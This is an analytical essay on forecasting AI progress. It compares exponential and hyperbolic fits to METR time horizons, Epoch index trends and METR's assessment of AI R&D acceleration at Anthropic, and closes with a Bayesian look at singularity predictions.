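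The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, and a model's horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Suppose the next doubling of the horizon takes four months. The curve H = C/(t* − t)^q, where H is the horizon, then requires the following:

| Curve | Length of successive doublings (months) | Time until the horizon is infinite |
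|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | never |
| q = 3 | 4, 3.2, 2.5, 2.0, 1.6 | 19 months |
| q = 1 (a pure hyperbola) | 4, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 8 months |

These patterns differ so much that a year or two of good data should be enough to tell them apart. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time at about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Because these periods overlap, a single speed-up around 2024 would produce the same sequence as a steady fall. METR then corrected its method in March, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, so the doubling time doesn't seem to have kept falling.

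The measurement has serious limits. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, the horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50 percent success rate but only 27 minutes at 80 percent, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports. Few of the tasks were long, and METR thought the upper end of its estimated range, over 20 hours, was probably noise. In May 2026 METR said that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it had then. An exponential and a hyperbola differ most at long horizons, so the measurements were unreliable in the range that would best distinguish the two.

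METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment. For example, when METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

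AI agents perform worse on real work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The October rates imply a 50 percent time horizon of perhaps two or three hours, whereas METR had measured at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the spring.

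The trend in OpenAI's figures is less disappointing than the level. In both months, doubling the task length lowered the success rate by about 10 percentage points, so a gain of 22 or 23 points corresponds to about two doublings of task length. Two doublings in seven months is close to METR's pace. However, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam finds from OpenAI's data that the task length at an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. Both readings may be right, since reliability can improve more slowly than average performance, but neither suggests hyperbolic growth.

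The Epoch Capabilities Index is also evidence against hyperbolic growth. Epoch AI, which maintains the index, found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. In September 2026, it estimated that the score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The index behaves like a logarithm (a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points), so a steady gain in points corresponds to exponential growth. If growth were hyperbolic, the yearly gain would double each time the number of years left before the singularity halved. For a singularity at the start of 2029, the yearly gain should have increased by almost 90 percent between September 2024 and September 2026. Epoch's figures show no increase close to that size for the field as a whole.

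### Hyperbolas fitted to AI data

A LessWrong user called Valentin2026 nevertheless fitted a hyperbola to METR's horizons soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR* gives a different singularity date for each value of q:

| q | Singularity date |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 |
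| 5 | 11 December 2027 |

Valentin2026 called it funny that the third date is two days after the 1960 paper's doomsday. He didn't claim that machines would become superintelligent on that day. An infinite horizon would only mean that AI could do any METR-style task, however long. Three of the five dates have now passed, and models still fail at many long tasks.

The hyperbolas had seemed to fit much better than an exponential because Valentin2026 had fitted them to the horizons themselves and the exponential to the horizons' logarithms. Another user, gjm, explains this mistake in *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than exponential*. Fitting logarithms allows large errors in the largest values, and these errors dominate when one then measures the fit on the original scale. With both curves fitted to the horizons, the total squared error was 0.107 for the exponential and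 0.209 for the hyperbola with q = 2. The exponential also fit better when gjm fitted both to the logarithms. Valentin2026 accepted the correction.

The hyperbolic fit also suggested exponential growth, because it kept improving as q rose to 40, and a curve with such a large q is almost an exponential. But gjm warns against extrapolating the exponential far. A double exponential fits about equally well and grows much faster later on, while an S-curve also fits and levels off.

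In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, Pedersen tried the same thing in early 2026, half as a joke, with five measures: scores on MMLU (a test of general knowledge), the amount of text a dollar buys, the time between major model releases, the share of code written by the AI assistant Copilot, and the number of papers about "emergent" AI behavior. When he fitted all five together, the best-fitting singularity date was always the latest one he allowed, because a hyperbola with a very distant singularity is practically a straight line.

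He then looked for measures that fit best at some particular date and worse on either side of it. Only the count of papers did, and it gave a Tuesday in 2034. The date therefore concerns researchers' interest in AI. (When a reader found errors in three MMLU scores, the corrections didn't move the date by a millisecond.)

Pedersen concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while people are getting excited at an accelerating rate. His claim about people is fair, but his data can't support the one about machines. MMLU scores can't exceed 100 percent, so they could never follow a hyperbola for long. He also took the logarithm of the amount of text per dollar, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth. For Copilot, he had only two data points. His test for a peak is still a good one, and Korotayev's R² of 0.9989 would mean more if it fell noticeably when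 t* moved.

Growth can also speed up for years without being hyperbolic. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual pace of 8-fold in early 2026. Most of this acceleration came from Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total, because its revenue had been growing tenfold a year while OpenAI's grew three- to fourfold.

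Two companies can illustrate Hanson's picture of growth modes on a small scale. Suppose one starts with 90 percent of their combined revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while the other starts with 10 percent and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, then 5.1-, 6.6-, 8.2- and 9.2-fold in the next four. Someone who saw only the first four years might well fit a hyperbola to them, but neither company's growth rate has increased, and the combined rate can never exceed tenfold a year.

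OpenAI's figures for pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, look more like a step. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, models improved little on this measure in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and then improved sharply. Part of the jump may be an artifact of how OpenAI measured it.

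### A measured speed-up

The best evidence that AI progress is accelerating comes from inside one company, Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, reviewing internal test scores, computing use and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the rate since October 2025 is 1.9 times the earlier one (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the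 reason. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica 2026) reports that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, with a tentative estimate of about 80 percent.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better. Employees guessed in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treats this as very weak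 evidence.

The size of a speed-up can also depend on where one puts the break in the trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports Anthropic's earlier estimates, made when it had just finished Claude Mythos Preview. The yearly gain rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 points with the break one model later, at Opus 4.6. The 67.4 figure depends on a few months of data.

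METR's result is easy to turn into a singularity date. The midpoint of the earlier period is about the start of 2025, and that of the later one is about 1.3 years later, in April 2026. If the yearly gain in index points follows a hyperbola and rises by a factor a between the two midpoints, the singularity comes 1.3/(a − 1) years after the second.

| Acceleration | Implied singularity date |
|---|---|
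| 1.1 | 2039 |
| 1.4 | 2029 |
| 1.9 | 2027 |
| 2.9 | end of 2026 |

METR's main estimate gives 2027, and the estimate with other companies' models gives 2029. These are exactly the dates from the two milestone lists, but the match is worthless as evidence because any two rates produce a date as long as the second is higher. The same two rates could come from a single doubling of the pace with no further acceleration, which would not lead to a singularity.

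A doubled pace also doesn't show that the feedback loop has become self-sustaining. The loop that Cunningham and colleagues estimated is too weak to sustain itself, yet it could eventually more than double the pace of algorithmic progress. The useful test is whether the pace keeps rising. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent this in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work, and it isn't confident in its current view.

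### "In the singularity"

Some heads of AI companies say that the singularity has started. The Axios article *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* collects their statements from 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk said much the same. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was in the "foothills" of the singularity.

Axios defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution. The claim is defensible in that sense, since METR found that AI is speeding up the development of AI, but people still choose the research goals and check the results. The statements come from people whose companies raise money on the promise of rapid progress, and they are unrelated to t*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the phrase "the AI exponential", which, taken literally, rules out a singularity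 date because exponential growth never becomes infinite at a finite time.

Forecasts for advanced AI span more than two decades. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's result puts AI that fully improves itself less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that research will be close to fully automated by the end of 2027. In July 2026, the community on the forecasting site Metaculus expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. In the spring, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts about a harder test, AI that beats the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Their median was 2050, assuming that such AI arrives before 2100. The survey came before METR's findings.

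The historical dates fall near the early end of this range, but they don't seem to have influenced it much. In 2021, according to Turchin, Metaculus gave a 50 percent chance of AI by 2045. The community's date has since moved more than a decade earlier, though the questions may not be identical. Forecasters were reacting to developments in AI, since no population or milestone curve changed in those years in a way that could explain the shift.

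Forecasting when advanced AI will arrive also requires guessing what companies and governments will do. For example, Thompson (2024) reports in *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)*, a running list of AI achievements, that Anthropic deliberately limited some of the abilities of Claude Fable 5.2 that most directly speed up AI development. Nobody could predict a decision like that from a curve fitted to the history of life.

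### What a breakthrough in 2027 to 2029 would prove

If AI becomes able to do nearly all AI research by itself between 2027 and 2029, some people will say that the hyperbolic models predicted it. We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much this should raise our confidence in the models. The numbers here are illustrative.

Let H be the hypothesis that history follows a hyperbola which advanced AI will complete around t*. Give H a probability of 5 percent to begin with. Suppose that the chance of a breakthrough in those three years is 80 percent if H is true and 40 percent if H is false, since the recent progress of AI makes an early date fairly likely anyway. After a breakthrough, the probability of H is

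(0.05 × 0.8)/(0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.4) = 0.04/0.42

or about 9.5 percent. The breakthrough nearly doubles the probability of H, and H is still probably false. If the three years pass without a breakthrough, the probability falls to 1.7 percent.

The result depends mostly on how likely the breakthrough was without H:

| Chance of a breakthrough if H is false | Probability of H after a breakthrough | Probability of H after none |
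|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 1.2% |
| 40% | 9.5% | 1.7% |
| 70% | 5.7% | 3.4% |

The more strongly someone already expects advanced AI soon for reasons unrelated to history, the less an AI breakthrough supports the historical models.

The 1960 paper forecast an overcrowded planet, and others attached AI to its date later, when computers were already advancing quickly. Its curve would deserve more credit if the paper had forecast AI, because a breakthrough in exactly these years would have seemed very unlikely in 1960.

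Researchers also disagree about what the models predict. Korotayev himself interprets t* as the sign of a slowdown. Suppose that, if H is true, his reading and the explosive one are equally likely, and that the chance of a breakthrough is 20 percent under his reading and 80 percent under the explosive one. The chance given H is then 50 percent. Because H allows for either outcome, neither would be strong evidence for it, and a breakthrough would raise its probability only from 5 to about 6 percent.

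### What the curves are good for

The long-run record is a good reason not to assume that growth will continue at its current rate. Anyone in 1700 who expected population to keep growing at the rate of the previous three centuries would have been wrong by a factor of at least nine by the 1960s. Those who took the acceleration of the 1960s as permanent were wrong too. A forecast of steady growth for the next century therefore needs an argument just as much as a forecast of explosive growth does. The record supports giving much faster growth a real probability, but it doesn't show when that growth would come.

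The fitted dates can also serve as a very broad starting guess about timing for someone who knows nothing about AI. Suppose that guess is 2045, with a standard deviation of 30 years to cover the spread of published dates and some of the doubt about the models. Suppose direct evidence about AI points to 2033, with a standard deviation of 10 years. The usual way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each by the inverse square of its standard deviation. The historical guess then gets a tenth of the weight, and the combined date is 2034. If better measurements of AI cut the second standard deviation to 5 years, the historical guess gets less than 3 percent of the weight and moves the 2033 date by about four months.
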